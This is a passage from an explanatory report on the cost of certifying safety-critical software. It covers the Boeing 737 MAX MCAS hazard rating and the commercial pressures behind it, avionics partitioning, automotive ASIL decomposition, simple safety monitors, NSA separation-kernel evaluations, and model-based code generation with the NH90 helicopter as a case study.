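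Flight hours are even less informative about security, because attackers look for inputs that normal flying never produces. Software with decades of safe service can still contain an exploitable flaw that its owner would need to fix quickly. Aviation Today reported Hickey's view that older designs, which made up more than 90 percent of the commercial fleet, lacked the protections built into newer aircraft such as the 787.

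## Cost and schedule pressure in the Boeing 737 MAX certification

Boeing's wish to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots affected both the 737 MAX's crew alerts and how the company described MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". Outsiders can follow this rating in unusual detail because congressional investigators later obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

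### What MCAS did

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing needed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of the aircraft's new engines. They were larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This made the nose tend to pitch up at high angles of attack. In a tight high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots pulling on the control column felt the resistance slacken when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added MCAS, which ran in the flight control computer and pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail.

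MCAS took its readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, switching sides with each flight. The original version also required a high g-force to activate and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing made it more powerful because the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The new version could activate in slow, ordinary flight and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now set it off. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS activated again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, it reactivated more than 20 times.

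Boeing had already designed a more cautious version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

### How the hazard came to be "major"

Engineers could not rate the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation without deciding how pilots would respond to it. Boeing made a simulator move the stabilizer as MCAS would and observed how its pilots coped, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But the simulator left out the other effects of a broken sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

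Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognize the problem and would need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it. It also assumed they would trim away the extra force immediately and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The company made these assumptions for all its models, based on FAA guidance.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel of regulators called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, notes that FAA guidance for test flights often gives pilots one second to recognize a fault and three to react. Manufacturers seemed to assume the same four seconds in their designs. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The original version would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, but the revised version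 could keep moving the stabilizer for about nine seconds, to 2.5 degrees, so a slow response had become much more dangerous.

The panel found no studies to support the four-second figure. It cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

Boeing's rating varied with the flight conditions. The table adds the targets and software levels that normally go with each class.

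| Situation | Unwanted activation | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Major | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Tight turn beyond normal flight, response in about 4 seconds | Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Same turn, response after more than 10 seconds | Catastrophic in the simulator, but Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating | About 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it | A |

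Boeing met the "hazardous" target with a calculation that the panel questioned. Boeing assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in this outer part of its flight range, and multiplied that by the probability of a system failure. Since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, the system itself could fail about once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which conditions to test in flight and should not count toward a reliability target.

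The last row of the table comes from simulator tests in 2012. One Boeing pilot, with help from a colleague, stopped the runaway in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked by email whether trained pilots would react quickly enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should choose "catastrophic" because some would not. Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating. It recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule specifically required Boeing to tell the FAA about it, and the House Transportation Committee found no sign that anyone had.

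Engineers raised the right questions again before certification. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against his trim inputs, an engineer asked how it would respond to a faulty angle-of-attack reading. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that the problem required no redesign and that the planned changes were too small to need more flight tests. Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. It had reassessed the hazard in the simulator after making MCAS more powerful and kept the same rating.

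### What a higher rating would have required

A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design, because one faulty sensor could set off the failure. Boeing would have had to make MCAS compare both sensors or limit its power so that pilots could always overcome it. A "hazardous" rating for normal flight would not automatically have ruled out a single sensor, but Boeing would have had to show a failure rate of about one in ten million hours without the 1 in 1,000 allowance. That would have been difficult for a sensor on the outside of the fuselage. The House report cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged such sensors on US aircraft.

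The effect on the software is less clear. A "major" hazard usually leads to Level C, but the supplier may have built the flight control computer's software to a different level. MCAS shared that computer with the autopilot. If one function on a computer needs Level A, any software that could disturb that function must normally meet Level A too, so the MCAS code may have met a higher level than its hazard rating required.

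A higher software level would probably not have prevented the crashes. MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading and moved the stabilizer, as its requirements specified. As with the wrong elevator limit in the earlier example, a team could have met every Level A objective and still delivered software that relied on one sensor. The hazard rating mattered mainly because it determined how much protection the whole system needed.

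### The money at stake

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 in response to the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's competing aircraft. It believed it had no time to design a new airplane. One of the program's main goals was that pilots who flew the 737 NG could switch to the MAX with no more than "Level B" training, which they can complete on a computer. (The FAA's training levels also run from A to E, but they are unrelated to software levels, and E is the most demanding.)

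Simulator training would have been expensive and slow. Only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide in January 2020. Southwest Airlines had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots.

Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest, Boeing would owe the airline $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous 737 generation interchangeably. Boeing would also reimburse some training costs if the FAA required simulator sessions or more than ten hours of training. The House committee puts the potential bill at nearly $400 million, but this includes 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. The payment would have been $280 million for the 34 aircraft Southwest had received and the 246 it had on firm order in October 2019.

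In July 2014, two years before the FAA made its provisional decision, Boeing also promised publicly that pilots would not need a simulator course. In March 2014, a senior employee had warned that new alerts on the MAX might require more training, with "very severe consequences" for the program.

MCAS posed the same risk. In May 2013 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, listed its effect on training among the program's open concerns. That month a group of employees discussed how to describe the software and warned in their minutes that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

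On March 30, 2016, senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud charges in 2022.

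### Training, production and software costs

These records are strong evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid pilot training, but they contain much less information about the cost of certifying software. The 2013 minutes mention certification, but the costs specified in Boeing's tracking database are for changes to manuals, training and maintenance instructions.

Software cost is also an unlikely motive for the MCAS design. Suppose MCAS took 2,000 lines of code, an invented figure. At $147 a line, the earlier estimate for the Brazilian flight controls, writing all of it to Level A would cost about $294,000. That is roughly a thousandth of the $280 million at stake in the Southwest contract. Even the $1 million that people often quote for changing a line of avionics code would be small by comparison. Every MAX already had two sensors, so using both would not have required buying another. Boeing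 is more likely to have worried that using the second sensor would lead to a new alert or procedure, and so to more training.

The House committee found that Boeing made extensive efforts to cut costs, keep the MAX on schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing rewarded Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, with company shares after the first flight in January 2016, partly for keeping the program on schedule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also received reports of signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who made certification decisions for the FAA.

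Production can put pressure on a regulator, as it did with Boeing's larger 787. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without some of their lightning protection before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change in February 2019, and a week later FAA management overruled the office. One FAA official told committee staff that building the wings first allowed Boeing to argue that a refusal would cost it millions. The agency's head of aviation safety replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval.

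### Where the accounts disagree

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, puts the most weight on commercial pressure. It accuses Boeing of concealing important information and the FAA of failing to oversee the company.

The international panel focused on how information reached the FAA. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated some of them when the software became more powerful. The FAA received the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that did not detail the assumptions. The panel believes that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots control with the column.

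The FAA contributed to this by delegating so much of the certification work to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. It initially kept approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but delegated that too in December 2016, three months before certification. The US Transportation Department's special committee also emphasized fragmented communication and noted that nobody had been required to assess the safety risk of the whole system.

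Boeing rejects the charge of concealment. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers by name and had called it new. It also said it had told the FAA about extending MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. Its engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could handle one with well-understood techniques. Teal and the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, maintained that Boeing kept the two generations alike for safety. Leverkuhn's reason was that a pilot might fly both on the same day. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no violations of the rules.

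The NTSB's findings make it hard to argue that Boeing chose the "major" rating for MCAS simply to save money. Boeing applied the same assumptions about pilots to its other aircraft, and the FAA accepted them, so Boeing might well have chosen the same rating without the Southwest contract. Teal and Leverkuhn also said they had been largely unaware of that contract. Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. If that is true, he can't have knowingly traded those risks for money.

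The commercial goals may still have affected what happened when engineers had doubts. Accepting the existing rating required no further work, while a higher one would have meant more analysis, probably a redesign and perhaps more training, all of which the program was trying to avoid.

### What Boeing saved and what it lost

Boeing estimated in its 2019 results that the grounding, which the FAA lifted in November 2020, would cost about $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines and extra production costs. That estimate is 47 times the $395 million that Boeing might have owed Southwest if the airline had used all its options. On these figures alone, risking a grounding to avoid the payment would make financial sense only if the chance of a grounding were below about 2 percent.

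The calculation leaves out the deaths and what Boeing might have owed other airlines. It also assumes that a safer MCAS would have triggered the whole payment, but the FAA might have accepted a two-sensor version without simulator training. In that case, the single-sensor design would have saved Boeing little more than the cost of some engineering work.

### The incentive to understate a hazard

The 737 MAX shows how a company's interests can affect a hazard rating even if no one falsifies a number. Ratings depend on judgments, such as how quickly a surprised pilot will act, and the company that makes a judgment pays for the extra work if it is pessimistic. Boeing's test results supported both a "hazardous" and a "catastrophic" rating for the same failure.

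The 737 MAX case alone can't show how often cost and schedule pressure leads companies to understate hazards. Investigators rarely get 600,000 pages of records about an aircraft that hasn't crashed, so nobody knows how many companies resist that pressure or how many understated hazards have never caused an accident.

Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. That December, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The law also set the deadline for modern crew alerts. The FAA must now check the assumptions about human behavior behind critical design features before it delegates their approval. The law lets the FAA vet the company employees who act on its behalf and penalizes managers who interfere with their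 work.

The international panel had also urged the FAA to replace its system safety guidance, which the panel called "geriatric". An advisory group had recommended new rules in 2001, and the FAA issued its current guidance in 2024. These reforms make it harder to hide or overlook a doubtful assumption, but the manufacturer still performs the hazard analysis and saves money if the hazard rating is lower.

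## Reducing the amount of software held to the highest level

A company can also lower its costs by designing the system so that less of its software must meet the highest level, even if the hazard ratings stay the same. Suppose the flight control computer also runs a maintenance program that logs faults for mechanics. The log matters little to safety, but a bug in the program could overwrite the table of elevator limits or keep the processor busy when the flight controls need it. Under the rule for shared computers mentioned in connection with MCAS, the maintenance program must meet Level A too, unless something isolates it from the flight controls.

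This rule can discourage useful software as well as raise costs. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, notes that it gives companies a reason to leave out features that could make an aircraft safer, such as continuous self-tests and advisory messages to pilots.

Older airliners gave each major function its own computers, so faults rarely spread from one function to another. But a large aircraft could need as many as 50 processors for these functions, all of which took up space and needed power, cooling and maintenance. Partitioning isolates software components so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. This allows functions to share a computer while each keeps its own software level.

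### How partitioning works

Many avionics operating systems follow ARINC 653, a specification that an airline industry committee first adopted in 1996. They give each application a partition with its own memory and processor time. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations* (Krodel, 2004), a report for the FAA, explains how the partitioning works.

To separate the partitions' memory, the system integrator (the company that combines the applications) writes a configuration table listing how much each partition gets. When the computer starts, the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses this table to set up address translation tables. The processor's memory management unit then checks every address a program uses, converting it into a physical location if it belongs to the program's partition and blocking the access if it doesn't. Applications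 run in a restricted mode that prevents them from changing the translation tables, and the kernel should not change them either once the applications are running.

To divide processor time among applications, the integrator draws up a fixed schedule, called a major frame, which repeats for as long as the computer runs. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three applications and a 30-millisecond frame, the shortest period into which all three of their cycles fit.

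| Application | Must run every | Needs at most | Runs per frame | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ms | 1 ms | 6 | 6 ms |
| B | 6 ms | 2 ms | 5 | 10 ms |
| C | 10 ms | 3 ms | 3 | 9 ms |

The applications need 25 of the 30 milliseconds. In one workable schedule for the first 10 milliseconds, A runs for 1, B for 2, C for 3, A for 1 and B for 2, which leaves 1 unused. A hardware timer interrupts at the end of each window, and the kernel then starts the next application. If C gets stuck in a loop, it loses its own results, but A and B still run on time. Applications can exchange data only through channels the integrator has defined.

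Everything now depends on the kernel, so it must meet the highest level of any application it hosts.

### When partitioning pays

A 100,000-line program would take about 16,700 person-days at 6 lines per person-day, a rate within the Level A range given earlier. If only 10 percent of it needs Level A and the team can write the rest at 40 lines per person-day, the total falls to about 3,900 person-days, plus the effort needed for the partitioning layer.

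That comparison overstates the benefit of partitioning, because development of an easy program like the maintenance log would not slow to 6 lines a day just to meet Level A. The last column of the table therefore assumes that Level A makes the less critical code only 1.5 times as expensive, the lowest estimate given earlier.

| Share needing Level A | Person-days with partitioning | Saving if all Level A code takes 6 lines a day | Saving if Level A costs 1.5 times as much |
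|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,920 | 12,750 | 1,125 |
| 50% | 9,580 | 7,080 | 625 |
| 90% | 15,250 | 1,420 | 125 |

Partitioning reduces total effort only if the partitioning layer takes less work to develop than it saves. At 6 lines a day, the higher estimate of the saving, 12,750 person-days, is enough to develop 76,500 lines of Level A operating system, and the lower estimate, 1,125 person-days, is enough for only 6,750. A commercial kernel may have 100,000 to 200,000 lines, according to a vendor quoted in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). A company that developed a kernel of that size for a single program would spend more effort than it saved, even on the higher estimate. It needs either a very small kernel or one whose cost it can share with other projects.

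A Dutch team chose a small kernel to partition the software in a helicopter's display management computer, which mixed Levels A, B and E. Keuning (2000), in *Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice*, reports that the team had considered building everything to Level A, because the less critical part was fairly small. That might have been the better choice based on initial effort alone, but partitioning would make later changes much cheaper. One method of memory protection would have slowed the software by up to 50 percent, so the team used another.

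Partitioning took about 1 percent of the development effort and 1 percent of processor time in the certified system. Keuning states that reduced verification easily made up for this, but gives no figure for the saving.

A small safety function also has fixed costs. These include the process documents mentioned earlier and, according to Solcept, protection against hardware faults.

Partitioning can also reduce the fixed cost of issuing a new version, the cost that made the ten-line fix so expensive. Krodel expects recertification to cost less if a change stays inside one partition and doesn't affect other partitions' memory, process timing or the major frame. Even a small change can fail to meet these conditions. If application B needed 2.5 milliseconds per run instead of 2, the frame would have enough spare time, but the integrator would have to move some windows and check every deadline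 again.

### Approving the parts separately

Integrated modular avionics extends partitioning to a set of shared computers that run many of an aircraft's functions. DO-297, the industry guidance for it, lets a company seek acceptance incrementally, for the computing platform, each application, the combined system and finally its installation in the aircraft. The FAA recognizes this approach in *AC 20-170*, which provides for acceptance letters and the reuse of accepted components.

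Boeing's 787 has such a system, and in 2014 Boeing ordered a related one for the 777X. GE (2014), the supplier, said the system eliminated several boxes and hundreds of pounds of wire, and that developers might have to test and certify only the functions they had changed. GE was promoting its own product, and the announcement includes no figure for the certification work saved.

A company can also seek acceptance for a single piece of software, such as an operating system or a library. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the developer states for each DO-178B objective whether it claims full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the user's system and what work remains. The FAA issues an acceptance letter after approving the first product or piece of equipment that contains the component. Later customers who leave the component unchanged and stay within its limits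 can normally use it without another FAA review of its data.

Customers must still test the component on their own hardware, check its timing and memory use, and analyze how it interacts with the rest of the software. They must also judge whether its derived requirements create a hazard in their aircraft. If they use a different compiler from the one the developer assumed, they lose credit for the objectives that depend on the compiler.

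The first user probably has to do extra work, so the approach is worthwhile only if enough later projects reuse the software. In 2005 a Rockwell Collins manager told Aviation Today that reusing software under the old system could take more than half the original certification effort if a different FAA office handled the project. But BAE Systems had calculated that the new route would cost more than the old one for the flight controls of the S-92 helicopter. BAE's director of software engineering saw a real benefit only with four or five very similar applications.

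Suppose making a component reusable adds $600,000 to the $1 million cost of its first certification, but cuts the cost of each later approval from $500,000 to $300,000. The company would recover the extra $600,000 after three later projects.

Operating systems are good candidates because many customers need the same one. Avionics Today's *LynxOS RTOS Ready for Market Entry* (2014) describes LynxOS-178 as the first off-the-shelf system to receive this FAA acceptance. DDC-I, another vendor, still recommends the same route in its *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026).

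### Splitting a requirement between two components

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, allows engineers to divide one demanding safety requirement between two independent components, a method called ASIL decomposition. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one component can keep ASIL D while the other follows only ordinary quality management. Each component must be able to meet the safety goal alone, and engineers must show that a common cause is unlikely to make both fail. They must still test the integrated result to ASIL D.

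Whether two ASIL B components cost less than one ASIL D component depends on the cost estimate used. The article on ISO 26262 discussed earlier suggests multipliers of 2 to 4 for ASIL B and at least 10 for ASIL D, so two ASIL B components would cost 4 to 8 times the baseline, less than one ASIL D component. Solcept gives ASIL B a factor of 5 and ASIL D a factor of 7, so two ASIL B components would cost 10 times the baseline, more than one ASIL D component. Decomposition is more likely to save money when one of the components is small or would be needed in the car anyway.

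An electronic throttle is a typical case. A large program calculates how far to open the throttle, taking account of fuel economy, emissions and comfort. A much smaller one uses the pedal position to work out how much power the driver could reasonably be asking for, and cuts the power if the engine produces more than that. If the two programs are sufficiently independent, only the small one has to meet the full ASIL.

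### A simple monitor for a complex controller

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to control software. A complex controller normally runs the system. A simple monitor hands control to a simple backup controller if the system is about to leave the region in which the backup could keep it safe. The monitor, the backup and the switch between them must meet the high level. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 for drones, sets out a similar approach for aircraft.

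The monitor has to act before the danger arises. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary and is flying toward it at 20 meters per second. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers 10 meters before the backup takes over. If the backup can then slow the drone by 4 meters per second every second, the drone needs another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 meters to stop. The monitor must therefore start reacting at least 60 meters from the boundary, and earlier if there may be a tailwind. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary takeovers.

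If the complex controller has 50,000 lines and the monitor and backup together have 5,000, then at 6 lines a day the monitor and backup take about 830 person-days at Level A, while the controller would take about 8,300. This saving is available only if the monitor covers every serious hazard the controller could cause, because any hazard it misses still counts toward the controller's level.

The US Air Force's F-16 has had a related system since 2014, in which the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and flies a recovery maneuver if a crash is imminent. It is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service, but the Air Force didn't install it to avoid certifying other software, so it doesn't show how much this approach saves.

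Monitors can detect only the dangers they were designed to measure. The drone's boundary monitor tracks the drone's position but cannot detect whether someone is standing below. If the monitor and the controller use the same satellite receiver, one wrong position can cause errors in both. A monitor can also take over when nothing is wrong, as MCAS did, although MCAS was not a Simplex monitor. Engineers therefore have to rate the hazard of an unwanted takeover as well as a missed one.

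### Hazards that cross partitions

Partitioning stops one program from corrupting another's memory or taking its processor time, but a program can still send a wrong value through a permitted channel. A partitioned computer would have carried out MCAS's commands to the stabilizer as designed. In the Dutch helicopter system, Level A software could read data from less critical software, so the team had to verify that invalid data could not cause an uncontrolled failure.

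Integration also adds work, because the software that turns the configuration table into memory tables needs its own assurance evidence. An error in that software could remove the protection for every partition. Krodel adds that suppliers may have to reveal details of their programs' internal structure to the integrator, even if the integrator is a competitor.

The hardware can undermine isolation too. Partitions usually share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When one application's window ends, the cache is full of its data, and the next application runs slowly until it has loaded its own. If the cache holds 512 blocks and each takes 100 nanoseconds to replace (illustrative figures), refilling it takes about 51 microseconds, or 5 percent of a 1-millisecond window. Engineers can allow for this delay if they can find its upper limit.

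Transfers over a shared memory bus are harder to confine. Rapita Systems, which sells timing analysis tools, warns that one partition's memory traffic can continue into another's time window and slow that partition down. Interference between cores, described earlier, adds to the problem.

### The NSA's separation-kernel evaluations

The US National Security Agency (NSA) encountered these hardware problems when it tried to use isolation for security. A separation kernel is a small operating system core that keeps partitions apart and controls what passes between them. In 2007 the NSA published requirements for evaluating such kernels to a very high standard. INTEGRITY-178B, a kernel from Green Hills Software that is also used in aircraft, passed evaluation in 2008 on a relatively simple hardware platform.

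The US military wanted to use the certified INTEGRITY operating system on ordinary PCs. Staff who handled top secret, secret and unclassified material often had a separate computer for each. United States Central Command's *One Box* (2008) describes a design that would put all three on one computer and use INTEGRITY to keep them separate. The plan relied on INTEGRITY's existing certification, much as an avionics company might rely on a component that has already been accepted.

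In March 2010 the NSA concluded that evaluating a separation kernel on commodity hardware was infeasible because the hardware was too complex, according to *Formal Verification and seL4* (2023), lecture slides by Heiser, a developer of a rival kernel. The agency withdrew the requirements for evaluating separation kernels in 2011. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with cost, complexity, scalability and "assurance maintenance" (keeping the evidence valid as products change).

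Cost alone could have been a serious obstacle. Heiser gives a rule of thumb, credited to Green Hills, that software at the security level INTEGRITY reached costs $1,000 a line, almost seven times the $147 a line estimated earlier for the Brazilian flight controls.

Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the NSA still called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems". But the agency would no longer certify an operating system by itself, and wanted evidence about the whole system in which the kernel would run.

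Vendors disagreed about how much the old certificate still mattered. SYSGO, a competitor of Green Hills, argued that nobody had maintained such certificates since 2011, so the certified versions lacked fixes for flaws discovered later. Green Hills agreed that this was technically correct but called it irrelevant, because no vulnerabilities had been published for its kernel and the company gave customers updated evidence.

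Specialists were still naming similar hardware problems in 2018. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft*, by Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, collects 12 responses to a proposed replacement for the NSA's requirements. Some respondents pointed out that shared caches can leak information and that devices with direct memory access may bypass the kernel's protection. They also noted that many processors run firmware that has more privileges than the kernel and that the kernel has to trust but usually cannot inspect.

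Aircraft makers have an easier task than the NSA did, because they can choose a simpler processor, switch off features they don't need and fix the configuration for years. The move to multicore processors is reducing that advantage.

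## Generating certified code from models

Even with partitioning and monitors, some software must meet the highest level. Companies can try to produce it more cheaply by having a tool write the source code. In model-based development, engineers describe a program as a diagram precise enough for a computer to run, and a code generator translates the diagram into source code.

For the elevator limit, the model would have two inputs, the airspeed and the pilots' command. One block looks up the limit for the current airspeed, and another reduces any command that exceeds it. Engineers simulate the model on an ordinary computer, feeding in airspeeds and commands and comparing the results with the requirements. If the limit is wrong at low speed, they can correct it long before the flight control computer exists. The generator then turns each block into a few lines of C or Ada, which the team compiles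 and tests like any other source code.

If the aerodynamics team later makes the limit depend on the flap setting, engineers add an input to the model and generate the code again. This saves an afternoon of programming, but programming is not the main expense. The method's value depends on how much certification evidence it makes unnecessary.

### What DO-331 adds

The rules for certifying such software are in RTCA's *Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-331. According to the Model Based Aviation Consortium (2024), a Japanese industry group, its main distinction is between specification models, which express high-level requirements and leave out the internal design, and design models, which contain the low-level requirements, the architecture and the algorithms. Any model that a tool turns into code is a design model.

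A company can't use one model as both the requirement and the design. TASKING's *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement*, a guide from a development-tool vendor, shows that every permitted use of models starts from requirements above the model. Without those requirements, if an engineer entered the wrong elevator limit in the model, the generated code would contain the same error and still pass tests derived from the model.

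DO-331 also creates new work. The company needs model standards, rules about which blocks engineers may use and how they may connect them. It must also measure model coverage, meaning how much of the model its simulations have exercised. If an engineer left in a landing mode that no requirement mentions, this measurement would show that the simulations never exercised it. But Rapita Systems notes that model coverage doesn't replace coverage analysis of the generated code.

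Simulation replaces some reviews. MathWorks, which sells the modeling tool Simulink, says in *Qualified Model Verification* that simulation can help show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, are accurate and consistent, and contain correct algorithms. According to TASKING, simulation earns only partial credit toward verifying the object code. A desktop simulation doesn't run the compiled program on the aircraft's processor.

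### Qualified and unqualified generators

How much checking remains depends largely on whether anyone has qualified the generator.

| Activity | Unqualified generator | Qualified generator |
|---|---|---|
| Review the requirements above the model | Required | Required |
| Check the model against its standards and requirements | Required | Required |
| Check the source code against the model | Required | Covered by the qualification |
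| Test the object code on the target computer | Required | Required |
| Qualify the generator | Not required | Required |

*Generating Qualifiable Avionics Software* (Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, 2015) states that the output of a qualified generator automatically counts as verified. That can apply only to the step from model to source code, since the requirements may be wrong and the compiler may still introduce errors. The generator must first pass the strict qualification described earlier.

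A team with an unqualified generator has to treat the output much like handwritten code, but it can automate some of the checking with tools that are easier to qualify than a generator. ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, also requires evidence that source code complies with its design even when the code is generated from a model, according to *Testing auto generated code for safety critical systems* by LDRA, which sells testing tools.

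*Lessons Learnt from the Adoption of Formal Model-Based Development* (Ferrari, Fantechi and Gnesi, 2012) describes how a railway signaling company worked with an unqualified Simulink generator. The company makes equipment that brakes a train if the driver exceeds the speed limit or breaks a signaling rule. Its engineers ran the same tests on the model and the generated code and checked that the results matched. They also compared coverage. If the tests exercised every decision in the model but not in the code, the generator might have added something, and someone had to explain the difference. The engineers then used static analysis to search the code for errors that the tests could miss, such as division by zero.

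Verification cost fell by about 70 percent, and the number of bugs per module before verification fell from ten to three. Part of the saving came because the company switched from writing unit tests to achieve structural coverage to writing them to check functions. The generator also contributed, because its code was so uniform that the full static analysis procedure was worthwhile, which it was not on handwritten code.

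The company needed four years and three projects to get this far. In the first experiments, the generated program took four times as long to run, and the company had to upgrade the hardware. People still wrote the tests by hand, which accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the remaining cost of unit verification.

### When qualification pays

A company that qualifies its own generator pays once and saves on every project that uses it:

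Projects needed to break even = Q / (S − U)

In an invented example, a company spends $3 million to qualify a code generator. The generator saves $700,000 per project, but keeping it in use costs $100,000 per project, including training and renewed qualification when the tool changes. The net saving is $600,000 per project, so the company breaks even after five projects.

That comparison uses handwritten code as the baseline. Suppose an unqualified generator with automated checks would save the same company $400,000 per project after its own running costs. Qualification then saves only another $200,000 per project, and the company needs 15 projects to recover the $3 million.

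Few manufacturers have 15 similar projects, so it often makes sense to buy a generator from a vendor that spreads the qualification cost over many customers. Split across 30 projects, the $3 million would come to $100,000 per project, plus the vendor's margin.

### The NH90 helicopter

Airbus Helicopters considered this choice for the NH90, a military helicopter with 45 software variants for customers in 14 countries. Its engineers wanted to replace the component that stores data such as waypoints and radio settings. They found no commercial product they could get approved for the NH90, and thought qualifying their own generator would cost too much.

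Wölfl and colleagues at the University of Passau and Airbus Helicopters built an unqualified generator instead. Engineers describe the data that a variant needs in a model, and the generator produces the source code, unit tests, functional tests and trace links. The company then submits the output for approval as if people had written it. This reduces the work of producing evidence, but a mistake in the model can end up in both the code and its tests, so someone still has to check the model against separate requirements.

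To estimate the savings, the team interviewed two senior developers for about four hours and analyzed 18 years of change records.

| Task | Old component, by hand | New component, generated |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 4,160 hours | 4,848 hours |
| Add one type of record | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Make a special version of existing code | 320 hours | 80 hours |
| Link navigation records to one another | 1,432 hours | 504 hours |

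The generated version initially took 688 more hours to develop, or 17 percent. Engineers would need to add about 115 record types to recover that time through such additions alone, and they had added 30 in the old component's lifetime. The generator would have saved 180 hours on those 30 additions. The developers had also twice copied and adapted code for a special purpose, and the generator would have saved 480 hours on those two jobs. The total saving would have been 660 hours, slightly less than the extra time spent at the start.

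The navigation change alone would have saved another 928 hours, so almost all of the net benefit comes from one large, unexpected requirement. The saving might be bigger, since the paper equates 1,432 hours with 12 person-months, which would be 1,920 hours at the rate it uses elsewhere. New requirements seem to be common in this kind of software, as the team found 97 requests to change code written for a specific use, compared with 10 for the shared code.

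The researchers offer these estimates as illustrations, not predictions. The hours for the old component come from developers' memories, and those for the new one come from the people who built it. The new component was still being prepared for approval at Level C, so nobody yet knew what approval would cost. It was also a proper database, while the old one stored plain lists that could not refer to each other, so a better design written by hand might have achieved some of the same savings.

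### Vendor claims and independent results

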